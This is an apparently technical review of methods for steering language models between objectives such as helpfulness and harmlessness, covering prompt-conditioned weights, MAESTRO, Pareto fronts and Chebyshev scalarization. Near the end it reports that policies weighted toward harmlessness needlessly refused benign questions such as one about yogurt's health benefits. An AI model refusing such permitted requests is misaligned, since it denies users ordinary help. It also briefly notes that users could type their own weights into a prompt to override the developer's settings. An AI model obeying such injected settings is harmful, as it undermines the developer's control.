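A language model's responses already depend on its prompt, so a developer can train a single model to follow a trade-off stated in the prompt, without changing the architecture.

*Rewards-in-Context* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) trains a single steerable model with supervised fine-tuning. Reward models score every response in a dataset, and each objective's scores are rescaled to mean zero and standard deviation one. The method then adds the scores, rounded to one decimal place, to the end of the prompt and trains the model to produce the response. Bad responses stay in the data so that the model learns what low scores mean. At inference, the prompt contains the desired scores.

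Few responses in an ordinary dataset score highly on several objectives, so Yang and colleagues add an online stage. They choose a random target for one objective, set the targets for the others to their maximum, and have the model write responses. The reward models score the responses, and the method discards any that fall below a threshold on every objective. The model then trains on the rest, together with original examples that pass the same test.

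Users state weights, however, while the model needs target scores. Converting them in proportion would turn weights of 0.3 and 0.7 into targets at 30% and 70% of each objective's range, and better responses may well be available. Yang and colleagues instead use this rule for N objectives:

- If an objective's weight is at least 1/N, its target is the maximum score in the training data.
- If its weight w is below 1/N, its target lies at a fraction N·w of the range from the minimum to the maximum.

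With weights of 0.3 and 0.7, N is 2. The first weight is below one half, so its target is 2 × 0.3 = 60% of the way from the minimum score to the maximum. The second is above one half, so its target is the maximum. If scores on the first objective run from −2 to 3, the target in the prompt would be −2 + 0.6 × 5 = 1.0.

These targets may not be attainable. With equal weights, both are set to their maximum in the data, so the prompt specifies a response as helpful as the most helpful one and as harmless as the most harmless one. If no such response exists, the model has to extrapolate, and nothing in its training determines how it should trade helpfulness against harmlessness. The targets also depend on the most extreme scores in the dataset, so one outlier can change them.

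Gupta and colleagues avoid the conversion by putting the weights themselves in the prompt. Their method, multi-objective online DPO (MO-ODPO), repeats these steps:

1. Draw a random weight vector, rounded to one decimal place, and write it before the prompt, for example as "Helpfulness: 0.8, Harmlessness: 0.2".
2. Let the current policy write two responses.
3. Score both with the reward models, which see only the original prompt.
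4. Mark the response with the higher weighted sum as the chosen one, and apply the ordinary DPO loss.

Suppose the two responses have the same scores as policies A and D from the first section. The first response wins with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and the second wins with 0.3 and 0.7. Because the preferred response depends on the weights in the prefix, the policy can lower its loss by using them.

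But if one response is better on both objectives, it wins at every setting of the weights, and the policy can't learn from that pair how the weights should change its responses. Lee and colleagues point out that the method therefore needs a starting model whose responses already differ along both objectives. The DPO loss also uses only the order of the two weighted sums, so a narrow win counts as much as a wide one. And if one reward varies much more than the other, it determines the outcome of most comparisons, so Gupta and colleagues rescale the rewards first.

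Other methods change how the prompt expresses the trade-off. MOC, which He, Yang and colleagues described in *One model for all* (2026), conveys the weights through special tokens instead of ordinary text. *UC-MOA* (2025) replaces the numbers with a code for a utility function. Language models process numbers as pieces of text and can misjudge which of two is larger, a problem the code avoids. A utility function can also express preferences that a weight vector can't, such as a strong dislike of very low scores on any objective. But a code works only if it appeared in training, whereas a number between two that appeared in training might still work.

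Putting the weights in the prompt also makes it harder to control who sets them. If the weights are ordinary text at the start of the input, a user might type a second set in their message, and the developer would have to test whether the model follows it.

### Letting the weights set parameters

*Panacea*, by Zhong and colleagues, places the weight vector inside the network. Like LoRA, it adds a small trainable correction to each frozen matrix W₀, but it writes the correction as a sum of simple parts:

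W = W₀ + σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + … + σ_k u_k v_kᵀ + s · ( w₁a₁b₁ᵀ + … + w_m a_m b_mᵀ )

Each product of a column and a row, such as u₁v₁ᵀ, is a rank-one matrix, and the number in front of it, called a singular value, sets its strength. Training adjusts the columns, the rows, the singular values σ and the scale s. The weight vector supplies the remaining singular values. The products with singular values σ are the same for everyone, and each objective has one product of its own in every layer.

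For any fixed set of trained parameters, this correction is linear in the objective weights. The matrices for weights of 0.5 and 0.5 are exactly the average of those for (1, 0) and (0, 1), as in rewarded soups. But rewarded soups trains only the two ends and relies on the points between them being good, whereas *Panacea* draws weight vectors from the whole range and trains the model at each of them. However, the two ends have less freedom to differ in *Panacea*, because their matrices in each layer can differ only by the two parts that belong to the objectives.

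*COS-DPO* (2025) gives the model the weight vector as an extra input and trains it on the DPO losses of the objectives, each multiplied by its weight. A variant also takes the strength of the KL penalty as an input, so that people can adjust both the balance between objectives and how far the model departs from its starting point.

Gupta and colleagues see a practical disadvantage in methods that change the model's parameters. If thousands of people use a service with different weights on the objectives, the service may have to assemble different parameters for each query. If prompts steer the model instead, every query can use the same network.

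### Choosing which weights to train on

A steerable model learns from examples of particular weight vectors. *Panacea* and MO-ODPO draw these vectors from a probability distribution that the developers fix before training. Lee and colleagues argue that a fixed distribution can leave the model poorly trained for some weights.

Training maximizes the average of the weighted sum over the weight vectors drawn. Suppose 10% of those vectors are difficult. A change that raises the weighted sum by 0.2 on the other 90% and lowers it by 0.2 on the difficult ones improves the average by 0.16. Training will make that change, even though it makes results worse for the people who were already served worst.

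Both Gupta and colleagues and Lee and colleagues draw weights from a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over lists of non-negative numbers that sum to one. It has a positive parameter αᵢ for each objective, and the probability density of a weight vector is proportional to

w₁^(α₁ − 1) · w₂^(α₂ − 1) · … · w_m^(α_m − 1)

The average weight on objective i is αᵢ divided by the sum of all the α's, so α = (3, 1) gives the first objective three quarters of the weight on average. The size of the α's determines how closely the draws cluster. The table shows three settings with two objectives.

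| α | Where the draws fall | One objective has over 0.9 of the weight |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | Mostly near the ends | 41% of draws |
| (1, 1) | Evenly everywhere | 20% of draws |
| (5, 5) | Mostly near equal weights | 0.2% of draws |

No single setting seems to suit every task. Lee and colleagues found that α = (5, 5) worked adequately for harmlessness and helpfulness but collapsed the front for humor and helpfulness. Lowering α to (0.5, 0.5) restored it. They also note that Gupta and colleagues got their best results with 1.0 on one benchmark and 0.7 on another.

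Their own method, MAESTRO, changes the distribution during training. It puts the weights in the prompt, as in "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", followed by a short description of each objective. Its training objective is

max over θ, min over α, of the average over w ~ Dir(α) of w · J(π_θ(· | w))

Here π_θ(· | w) is the model with weights w in its prompt, and J is its reward vector. The formula describes a two-player game in which the policy adjusts θ to raise the weighted sum, and an adversary adjusts α to draw the weights at which the sum is lowest. If the adversary picked a single worst weight vector, its choice could jump abruptly from one vector to another. Lee and colleagues limit each α to between 0.001 and 100, so the adversary always draws from a neighborhood of weight vectors.

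Training begins with every α at 1 and repeats these steps:

1. Draw 8 prompts and a weight vector for each, and let the policy respond.
2. Score the responses. For each objective, replace the score with a smoothed rank between 0 and 1, roughly the share of the other responses in the batch that it beats. This keeps an objective with large numbers from dominating.
3. Compute R, the weighted sum of each response's ranks, and b, the average of R over the batch.
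4. For each objective, compute ĝᵢ = average of (R − b) · (log wᵢ − E[log wᵢ]), where E[log wᵢ] is the average of log wᵢ under the current distribution. This number is positive if responses did better when objective i had a high weight.
5. Multiply αᵢ by exp(−η ĝᵢ), where the step size η is 0.1 for two objectives and 0.3 for three.
6. Draw weight vectors from the new distribution for 64 prompts, and update the policy with PPO on the weighted sum of the original rewards.

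Suppose that α is (1, 1) and a batch has two responses, one with weights of (0.8, 0.2) and R = 0.7, the other with weights of (0.3, 0.7) and R = 0.4. Then b is 0.55, ĝ₁ is about 0.074 and ĝ₂ is about −0.094. The new α is (0.993, 1.009), and the average weight on the second objective rises from 0.5 to 0.504. This change is small, but such changes would add up if the policy kept doing badly on the second objective. If the policy did badly at balanced weights and well when either objective had most of the weight, both components of α would tend to grow, and the sampled weights would become more balanced.

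Lee and colleagues prove that if one model comes within ε of the best attainable weighted sum at every weight vector, it is also within ε of the best solution to the game. But a model that solves the game may still perform poorly at particular weights. They also describe the update of α as a heuristic, because the ranks depend on the other responses in the batch, which makes ĝ a biased estimate of the true gradient.

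Another problem is that the adversary looks for low weighted sums, and a low sum doesn't always mean that the policy is badly trained. A model that, for every weight vector, behaved like the best of the four policies from the first section would have a weighted sum of 0.9 with all the weight on helpfulness and 0.8 with all of it on harmlessness, but only 0.63 with weights of 1/3 and 2/3. The adversary would keep pushing towards those weights even though the model couldn't improve there. Lee and colleagues observe that returns are much higher at the ends than in the middle, and they conclude that the adversary concentrates on real conflicts, but the same pattern would appear in a perfectly trained model. The gap between the policy's weighted sum and the best attainable one would be a better target, but measuring it would require training separate policies for comparison.

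### Whether users still choose before they see the options

All of these methods are a-priori by Mukherjee and colleagues' definition. Multi-objective decoding and MAESTRO models need weights before they can generate any text. Rewards-in-Context can take target scores directly, but a person still has to supply them before seeing a response.

Rame and colleagues would dispute the label, since they describe the choice of coefficients in rewarded soups as "a posteriori". Their procedure tries many mixtures of the specialists, measures each on a few validation examples, and keeps the one that does best for the user, with no further training. Any steerable model can similarly generate the finite set that an a-posteriori method requires. A developer could run it at eleven settings, for example, plot the reward vectors and let people choose among them.

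This answer seems right but incomplete. The timing of the choice then depends on how people use the model, but choosing well by reading responses takes even more work with a slider than with five policies, because a slider has more settings. The slider's effect may also be uneven, as in the tax example, where a modest change in the weights made tax evasion the most likely answer.

Some methods don't require the user to state weights. Lee and colleagues mention Preference Orchestrator, which predicts a weight vector from each prompt. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) describes RMOD, which estimates the worst-case weights for each block of text during generation and chooses the text that does best under them. This makes generation less than 4.5% slower than with comparable decoding methods. However, RMOD protects whichever objective is doing worst,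 regardless of who is asking. Users don't have to choose weights because everyone gets the same rule for finding a compromise, which is the first position applied during generation.

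## Whether weighted sums can reach the whole front

Most of the methods above, across all three positions, use weighted sums. If weighted sums can't reach some part of the front, training these methods for longer won't produce the trade-offs there.

Lu and colleagues write that a weighted sum with fixed weights provably misses the non-convex regions of a front, which bend inwards. Zhong and colleagues prove that weighted sums can recover the entire front. Both claims can be right because the two groups make different assumptions about which policies are attainable.

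### Three answers and a coin toss

Suppose that a model has only three possible answers to the prompt about lowering taxes:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Weighted sum at (0.5, 0.5) | Weighted sum at (0.8, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evade taxes | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Move abroad | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| See an accountant | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

None of these answers dominates another, so if the model always has to give the same answer, all three are on the front. But no weight vector selects the accountant answer, because its weighted sum is always 0.4 and one of the other two always has at least 0.5.

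A point is supported if it has the highest weighted sum for some weight vector. The accountant's point is on the front but unsupported. *Double Fairness Policy Learning* (2026) has a similar example in which three fixed decision rules are all Pareto-optimal, but weighted sums find only two of them.

The accountant option is no longer on the Pareto front if the model can choose at random. Choosing between evading taxes and moving abroad with equal probability gives average scores of (0.5, 0.5), which dominate the accountant option's (0.4, 0.4).

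The same argument applies to any other dent in a front. With biased coins, the attainable averages form a convex set, which contains the whole line between any two of its points, so its outer edge can't bend inwards. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2024) proves a more detailed result for Markov decision processes, a standard model of step-by-step choices, such as a language model's choice of each next token. Over all random policies, the attainable averages form a convex polytope, a shape with flat sides, and policies without any randomness attain its corners. According to *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024), weighted sums can therefore find every Pareto-optimal policy, but the convexity holds only if policies may be random.

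A developer may still be unable to pick a particular point by setting weights. With equal weights, evading taxes, moving abroad and every mixture of the two have the same weighted sum, so training could return any of them. Any other weights select one of the two pure answers. A developer who wants average scores of (0.7, 0.3) would have to set the probability of each answer directly. Such a mixture is simple, since *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that a point on the edge between two neighboring corners needs a random choice in only one state.

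Ties of this size matter less when a model answers many different prompts. Suppose each prompt has a harmful answer scoring (h, 0) and a harmless one scoring (0, 1). The model switches between them when the weight on helpfulness is 1/(1 + h), which is 0.5 for h = 1 and 0.625 for h = 0.6. If h varies across thousands of prompts, a small change in the weights switches only a few answers, so the average scores move in small steps. The model can therefore reach intermediate averages without choosing between answers at random, although each answer is still extreme.

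### Averages and single answers

A user who asks about taxes receives one answer, not the average of several. Under the coin toss, the model recommends a crime half the time and emigration the other half. Someone who wants every answer to be at least a little helpful and a little harmless could reasonably prefer a model that recommends an accountant.

Suppose we judge every answer by the lower of its two scores. The accountant then gets 0.4 and the coin toss gets 0, because each of the coin toss's answers scores 0 on one of the objectives, even though its averages are both 0.5. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) argues more generally that weighted sums do not always adequately express what a user wants.

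The developer can fix this by scoring each response in training by the lower of its two rewards. Seeing an accountant then becomes the best answer, and ordinary RLHF can find it.

The KL penalty also gives the accountant some probability, but for a less useful reason. With β = 0.1, equal weights and a starting model that gives all three answers equal probability, the trained policy recommends the accountant about 16% of the time and each of the other answers about 42%. The average scores are (0.48, 0.48), slightly below the coin toss. The policy recommends the accountant only because of the penalty, which would give the same probability to an answer scoring (0.8, 0) in its place.

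The penalty breaks ties because it leaves only one best policy for each weight vector. With β = 0.01, the accountant almost disappears, and a helpfulness weight of 0.504 gives roughly (0.7, 0.3). Weighted sums can thus get as close as we like to any point on the line between the two pure answers. But the weights have to be very precise, since 0.51 already gives (0.88, 0.12).

### Why real models may have dents

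All of this assumes that the model can represent any mixture of policies. Lee and colleagues address this assumption in their analysis of MAESTRO. They prove that if a model is within ε of the best attainable weighted sum at every weight vector, its policies are approximately supported, provided that every objective has a positive weight. If an objective has a weight of zero, the policy might miss an improvement on it that wouldn't make the other objectives worse.

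Lee and colleagues' guarantee covers the whole front only if mixtures of attainable policies are also attainable and every point has positive supporting weights. They call this "an idealization for any single parameterization". They also count the effect of the KL penalty as part of ε. In the three-answer example, even a perfectly trained policy loses up to about 0.046 of the weighted sum because of the penalty. The loss is largest when one objective has a weight of about 0.57.

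A model with too few parameters can fail to represent a mixture. Suppose that a tiny model writes two sentences and can't make the second depend on the first. It writes each sentence in a helpful style with probability θ and in a harmless style otherwise, and an answer counts as helpful or harmless only if both sentences match. Its average scores are then

(θ², (1 − θ)²)

At θ = 0.5 this gives (0.25, 0.25), although tossing a coin to choose between the θ = 1 and θ = 0 models would give (0.5, 0.5). The front of this tiny model bends inwards, and weighted sums reach only its two ends. A transformer can avoid this problem because its second sentence can depend on its first. But a small LoRA correction might not be able to keep several styles separate.

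Sharing parameters across prompts could have a similar effect. In the example with many prompts, the model could switch one answer without changing the others. In a real network, an update that makes answers about medicines more cautious may do the same to answers about cooking, so some combinations of answers may be impossible to reach.

Developers can get around a dent in the front by running two models and sending a random share of prompts to each. With two objectives, a suitable mixture of two supported policies dominates any point inside the dent. However, developers then have to store and test a second model, and users still receive answers from one extreme or the other.

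Training can also miss a supported point by stopping at a local optimum. This failure isn't caused by the front's shape, and a different learning rate or starting point might fix it.

Lu and colleagues argue that the problem is especially serious for language models because the mapping from parameters to objectives is highly non-linear and non-convex, but such a mapping can still produce a convex front. For example, a model with one parameter θ might recommend evading taxes with probability σ(θ), where σ is the logistic function, and otherwise recommend moving abroad. Its scores are then (σ(θ), 1 − σ(θ)). Both scores are curved functions of θ, but plotted against each other they form a straight line.

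*SURF* (Jiang, Huang and Chen, 2026) relies on this kind of hidden convexity. It describes a policy by how often it visits each state and takes each action there, and includes the KL penalty in every objective. The problem is then convex, so weighted sums reach every Pareto-optimal point. The proof requires a one-to-one match between policies and these frequencies. This holds, given enough exploration, for a policy stored as a table with a separate entry for each action in each state, but no one has shown it for a transformer.

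### What changing the weights during training achieves

To get past the limits of fixed weights, Lu and colleagues change the rewards or the weights during training. They propose two methods.

The hypervolume-guided method keeps the developer's weights. After each training step, it measures how much hypervolume the new checkpoint (a saved version of the model) adds to that of the earlier checkpoints. It then multiplies all the weighted rewards in the next step by a factor between 0.5 and 2, using a larger factor for a larger gain. Multiplying every reward by the same factor can make training faster or slower, but it doesn't change which response has the highest weighted sum. In the standard version of GRPO, one of the training algorithms used with the method, the factor should even cancel out, because GRPO divides rewards by their spread within a group of responses.

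The gradient-based method does change the weights. It computes

Iᵢ = gᵢ · (g₁ + … + g_m)

for each objective, where gᵢ is the objective's gradient. It multiplies the objective's weight by an exponential of Iᵢ and rescales the weights to sum to one. An objective gains weight if its gradient is long and points the same way as the others.

This rule can make a conflict worse. For the earlier gradients g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (−2, 1), MGDA put a weight of 0.7 on objective 1. This rule instead gives more weight to objective 2, because I₁ is −1 and I₂ is 3. If the exponential is exp(0.1·Iᵢ), equal weights become 0.40 and 0.60, and a small step hurts objective 1 about 60% more than it would with equal weights.

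Lu and colleagues tested both methods on Qwen3-8B with math problems from Math500. The objectives were accuracy, short responses and clear reasoning steps. They compared their methods with three fixed weight vectors. One of these favored efficiency, with a weight of 0.25 on accuracy and 0.375 on each of the other two objectives. The table shows accuracy, response length and clarity for this vector and for gradient-based weights. The fixed-weight runs come from both experiments, which used different training settings.

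| Algorithm | Fixed weights, gradient experiment | Gradient-based weights | Fixed weights, hypervolume experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.835 / 842 / 0.950 | 0.836 / 650 / 0.980 | 0.837 / 650 / 0.970 |
| REINFORCE | 0.755 / 1361 / 0.825 | 0.802 / 1202 / 0.868 | 0.778 / 676 / 0.985 |
| RLOO | 0.830 / 824 / 0.940 | 0.820 / 701 / 0.980 | 0.830 / 565 / 0.967 |

In its own experiment, the gradient-based method did better than fixed weights on all three objectives with GRPO and REINFORCE, and on two of three with RLOO. But in the other experiment, which used a constant learning rate, fixed weights with GRPO did about as well as the gradient-based method had. With RLOO, they gave more accurate and much shorter responses that were slightly less clear. The training settings therefore made at least as much difference as the choice between fixed and changing weights.

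Changing weights during training may still be useful. When Lu and colleagues ran further tests with the same constant learning rate for every method, it again gave better trade-offs than fixed weights. The gradient-based method also took 6.1 fewer steps on average to reach its front. These results are reasons to use it for faster training, but they don't show that it reaches unsupported points. Each row in the table averages over non-dominated checkpoints, so the "front" includes the same model at different stages of training. Three fixed weight vectors are also too few to reveal the front's shape.

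The gains were also limited where the objectives conflicted most. Lu and colleagues report little benefit on Ministral-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where shortening responses reduced accuracy. If non-convex regions of the front were the main problem, we would expect a method that can reach them to help in such cases.

Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization*, repeat the claim about non-convex regions, but their theory shows that changing the weights is not enough. Their method, ParetoPO, starts with a version of the hypervolume-guided method. They prove that even if this stage tries weights across the whole range and nearly maximizes each weighted sum, it is guaranteed to cover only the supported points.

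ParetoPO's later stage ranks responses by dominance, so all three tax answers would share the top rank. Within a rank, it still favors responses with a higher weighted sum. The answer that recommends seeing an accountant would rank above a response that scores (0.3, 0.3), but it would never be favored over both extreme answers.

### Chebyshev scalarization

The standard alternative to a weighted sum is Chebyshev scalarization, which many papers spell "Tchebycheff". It starts from an ideal point z that has the best possible score on each objective, and it minimizes the largest weighted shortfall:

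max( w₁(z₁ − J₁), …, w_m(z_m − J_m) )

With an ideal point of (1, 1) and equal weights, the largest weighted shortfall is 0.5 for both evading taxes and moving abroad, and 0.3 for seeing an accountant. Chebyshev scalarization minimizes this shortfall, so it selects seeing an accountant. With suitable weights, it can select any Pareto-optimal point, whatever the shape of the front.

Chebyshev scalarization also helps on a front without dents. If randomized policies are allowed, weights of 0.7 and 0.3 select the mixture that scores exactly (0.7, 0.3), because both weighted shortfalls are 0.21 there. A weighted sum with the same weights would always select tax evasion. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* proves that the attainable set is convex but still recommends Chebyshev scalarization.

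Whether the accountant wins depends on whether the formula is applied to average scores or to each response. With average scores, the fair coin toss wins because its largest weighted shortfall is only 0.25. A developer who wants every answer to be balanced has to compute the shortfall for each response and then average the shortfalls.

Chebyshev scalarization is harder to use in training. RLHF can score each response by its own weighted sum, but the largest shortfall depends on the average scores, so the developer has to keep estimates of those averages and train on whichever objective is furthest behind. The method can also miss an improvement in one objective that wouldn't hurt the others. If helpfulness has the largest shortfall, raising harmlessness doesn't change that shortfall, so the method gives it no credit. *Double Fairness Policy Learning* uses a lexicographic version, which adds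 a second criterion to break ties.

### Spreading points evenly

Evenly spaced weights leave gaps even where weighted sums can reach the whole front. The table reuses the three tax answers with β = 0.1. The adjusted weights are chosen to space the points almost evenly.

| Even weights on helpfulness | Average scores | Adjusted weights | Average scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.00, 1.00) | 0 | (0.00, 1.00) |
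| 0.25 | (0.02, 0.98) | 0.435 | (0.24, 0.74) |
| 0.5 | (0.48, 0.48) | 0.5 | (0.48, 0.48) |
| 0.75 | (0.98, 0.02) | 0.565 | (0.74, 0.24) |
| 1 | (1.00, 0.00) | 1 | (1.00, 0.00) |

For a single prompt, Jiang and colleagues derive how fast the point moves along the front as the weight w on the first objective changes:

speed = (1/β) · √(w² + (1 − w)²) · Var(r₁ − r₂)

Var(r₁ − r₂) is the variance of the difference between the two rewards under the current policy. The formula includes the KL penalty in each objective. The variance is high when the policy gives each of the two extreme answers often, and low when it nearly always gives one of them. In the tax example, the point moves about 14 times as fast at w = 0.5 as at w = 0.75.

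For a real model this speed is unknown in advance, so their algorithm, SURF, estimates it from the results:

1. Start with evenly spaced weights and train a policy for each.
2. Measure the distance between the scores of neighboring policies, and add up these distances along the front.
3. Use the totals to estimate what fraction of the front lies before each weight.
4. Choose new weights that should divide the front into equal parts, moving only partway if the estimates are noisy.
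5. Continue training each policy with its new weight, and repeat from step 2.

Jiang and colleagues tested SURF on Reddit summaries with Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, using quality and faithfulness as the objectives. Each policy had the same training budget under SURF as under even weights. Spacing variation is the standard deviation of the gaps between neighboring points divided by the average gap.

| Method | Hypervolume | Spacing variation | Largest gap divided by smallest |
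|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soups | 0.75 | 1.69 | 161.2 |
| Even weights | 3.76 | 0.65 | 5.9 |
| SURF | 4.03 | 0.30 | 2.9 |

SURF more than halved the spacing variation. The gain in hypervolume was smaller than the standard deviation across the ten test batches, so it may be noise. The model is very small, and the theory covers only two objectives.

Evenly spaced points can still represent poor policies. In Deep Sea Treasure, a simple game in which an agent trades the value of a treasure against travel time, rewarded soups produced more evenly spaced points than SURF, but they lay behind the front. With weighted sums, SURF also can't reach the non-convex parts of a front, because it only changes which supported points a developer gets. Jiang and colleagues instead combined SURF with Chebyshev scalarization for two artificial problems with non-convex fronts.

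### How to measure the dents

None of these experiments measures how non-convex a language model's Pareto front is. Plots of policies trained on weighted sums can't show this, because perfectly trained policies would form an outward-bending front even if the true front curved deeply inward between them.

A better test would train one set of policies on weighted sums and another with Chebyshev scalarization, using the same model, data, KL penalty and compute. Suppose that two neighboring weighted-sum policies score (0.8, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.7), and a Chebyshev policy lands between them:

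- At (0.6, 0.45), it would lie behind the line that connects them, but neither would dominate it. If more training with equal weights still found nothing on or beyond the line, this would be evidence of a dent.
- At (0.6, 0.55), it would lie beyond the line and have a higher weighted sum than both neighbors at equal weights. Weighted-sum training should have found something at least as good, so the gap would come from poor optimization.

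A dent's depth would be measured by its distance from the line. Researchers would need several random seeds, because a shallow dent could easily be noise. They should also record the scores of individual responses, since two policies with equal averages can differ in how often they give a balanced answer.

Running five seeds for each of the two methods at eleven weight vectors would take a modest amount of compute, about 1,000 GPU hours at the rate of Lee and colleagues' separate RLHF runs.

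## Whether one model covers the front as well as many

A developer who wants many points on a front can train one policy per weight vector, combine a few specialists, or train one weight-conditioned model. Several experiments found that a shared model performed no worse than separate policies, and some found that it performed better. In principle, separate policies should give the best results, because each can devote all its parameters and training to a single weight vector and could copy whatever a shared model does there.

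### What each option costs

With m objectives and N weight vectors, where N is usually much larger than m, the options compare like this:

| Option | Training runs | Models to store | Work for each query |
|---|---|---|---|
| One policy per weight vector | N | N | Run one model |
| Specialists with averaged parameters | m | m | Assemble a model for the user's weights, then run it |
| Specialists with multiplied probabilities | m | m | Run m models for every token |
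| One model with the weights in its prompt | 1 | 1 | Run one model |

Storage matters little if the models differ only in LoRA corrections, so training and use make more of a difference.

Lee and colleagues, who developed MAESTRO, measured training time on an A100 for Llama-2 7B with two objectives. *COS-DPO* (Ren, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) did the same for Alpaca-7B on eight A100s.

| Option | Lee and colleagues, GPU hours | Ren and colleagues, hours on eight GPUs |
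|---|---|---|
| Eleven separate policies | 101.94 | 26.2 |
| Two specialists, averaged | 18.53 | 4.8 |
| One weight-conditioned model | 8.95 | 2.4 |

MAESTRO took under a tenth as long as the eleven policies and less than half as long as the fastest alternative. In both experiments the times are close to a ratio of 11 to 2 to 1, which matches the number of training runs each method needs. MAESTRO's single run was about as long as the run for any one of the eleven policies. The time saved therefore depends on whether one model can learn to handle every weight vector in the time a separate policy takes to learn one.

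A single model doesn't always take less time to train than several specialists. Gupta and colleagues trained their steerable model, MO-ODPO, for two epochs (passes through the data) and each specialist for one, so with two objectives the total training time was the same. After one epoch, MO-ODPO's responses changed little with the weights on the objectives, and more training widened the front considerably. In Lee and colleagues' tests, two other single models, Rewards-in-Context (RiC) and *Panacea*, needed extra stages or epochs and took about 20 hours each.

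### MAESTRO against the alternatives

MAESTRO puts the weights in the prompt and trains most on the weight vectors where the model scores worst. Lee and colleagues tested it on two datasets of user queries, HH-RLHF and BeaverTails, and on summaries of Reddit posts. BeaverTails consists largely of harmful requests. The table gives hypervolume for BeaverTails and the summaries, with the standard deviation over five random seeds.

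| Method | Harmlessness, helpfulness | Humor, helpfulness | Summary quality, faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soups | 8.79 ± 0.08 | 5.54 ± 0.14 | 0.92 ± 0.02 |
| Bone Soups | 9.48 ± 0.11 | 6.98 ± 0.37 | 1.47 ± 0.03 |
| RiC | 6.60 ± 0.22 | 4.55 ± 0.49 | 1.32 ± 0.04 |
| *Panacea* | 7.72 ± 0.32 | 4.46 ± 0.09 | 0.79 ± 0.02 |
| MAESTRO | 10.59 ± 0.22 | 8.87 ± 0.28 | 1.48 ± 0.11 |

On BeaverTails, MAESTRO's hypervolume was 12% and 27% larger than that of Bone Soups, the best alternative, and both differences were much larger than the variation between seeds. The two methods tied on summaries.

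Lee and colleagues also report the weighted sum at the weight vector where each method did worst, and the gap between that and its best. Adding the two gives the best weighted sum, which they don't report directly:

| Method | Harmlessness, helpfulness: worst | Best | Humor, helpfulness: worst | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soups | 0.29 | 2.33 | 0.35 | 2.35 |
| Bone Soups | 0.41 | 2.41 | 0.67 | 2.49 |
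| RiC | 0.02 | 2.19 | −0.05 | 2.26 |
| *Panacea* | 0.32 | 1.56 | 0.20 | 1.54 |
| MAESTRO | 0.76 | 1.92 | 1.08 | 2.19 |

MAESTRO has by far the highest worst case, but both soups and RiC have a higher best case. The best cases are probably at the ends of the front, where one objective has all the weight, since returns are much higher there than in the middle. A user who cares about only one objective may therefore do better with a specialist, while someone who wants a balance does better with MAESTRO.

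Gupta and colleagues saw the same pattern with different models. Their specialists, trained with online DPO and then averaged, scored highest on each single objective. MO-ODPO offered better compromises, because each specialist did badly on the objective it wasn't trained for.

The comparison with the eleven separate policies is harder to assess because Lee and colleagues give those policies' scores only in plots. They describe MAESTRO as matching or exceeding the separate policies. If it exceeded them, the separate policies fell short of their best, because each could in principle do whatever MAESTRO does at the same weight vector. The result shows that one run can compete with eleven ordinary runs, but it doesn't show that sharing a model doesn't worsen the results.

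Some of MAESTRO's advantage may also come from its prompt, which describes each objective and gives its weight. Lee and colleagues mention these descriptions only for MAESTRO. Without them, the front covered less at the extremes. The descriptions have little effect without training, though, since the same prompts barely changed the starting model's responses.

Putting the weights in the prompt also let MAESTRO handle objectives it hadn't been trained on together. When Lee and colleagues changed only the text before the query, a model trained on harmlessness and helpfulness covered most of a front for humor and helpfulness. Its responses covered four to five times the range of the starting model's. A developer using specialist models would have had to train a new one for humor.

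### Does the choice of training weights matter?

Lee and colleagues tested the adversary that chooses MAESTRO's training weights by replacing it with each of three fixed Dirichlet distributions on HH-RLHF. None of the three suited both pairs of objectives. The best one for harmlessness and helpfulness, α = (5, 5), collapsed the front for humor and helpfulness. MAESTRO matched or beat all three on both pairs, by a modest margin for humor and helpfulness and a large one for harmlessness and helpfulness.

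Gupta and colleagues saw two kinds of collapse. With a low α, their model for helpfulness and harmlessness gave answers that were either helpful or harmless, without balancing the two. On summaries, a high α made nearly all the responses cluster around one point. They concluded that developers can easily avoid both by choosing a suitable α.

Three fixed distributions are too few to show that no fixed distribution would match MAESTRO, but a developer has to train a model to find out whether a distribution works. Each run takes nine hours, so trying three would take about three times as long as training MAESTRO once.

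### Where MAESTRO doesn't win

On summaries, MAESTRO had the third-highest average weighted sum, at 0.604, behind *Panacea* at 0.670 and Bone Soups at 0.645. Its worst case ranked fourth of five.

The likely reason is that the two summarization objectives hardly conflict. Lee and colleagues measured how often two reward models ranked a pair of responses the same way. The models for harmlessness and helpfulness on BeaverTails agreed only 26% of the time, so a gain on one objective usually meant a loss on the other. The models for summary quality and faithfulness agreed 44% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. When Lee and colleagues replaced the reward model for summary quality with another, MAESTRO gave almost identical responses at every weight vector. Separate policies spread out only slightly, so there was little front for any method to cover.

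The scores also depend on the reward models. When Lee and colleagues rescored the responses with reward models that no method had trained on, MAESTRO stayed ahead and RiC's front fell far behind. The rescoring on HH-RLHF also showed that, with most of the weight on harmlessness, every method's policies needlessly refused to answer questions such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The original reward model had rewarded these refusals, but the new one penalized them.

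### How much to trust the baselines

Lee and colleagues ran all the competing methods themselves. They had no usable code for *Panacea* or MO-ODPO, so they wrote their own versions and tried three learning rates for each. They ran Bone Soups without its extrapolation step, because the released code tuned that step on data that overlapped with the training set. These choices are defensible, but they may have made the baselines weaker than the original versions. However, MAESTRO had a better front than Bone Soups at each of three learning rates.

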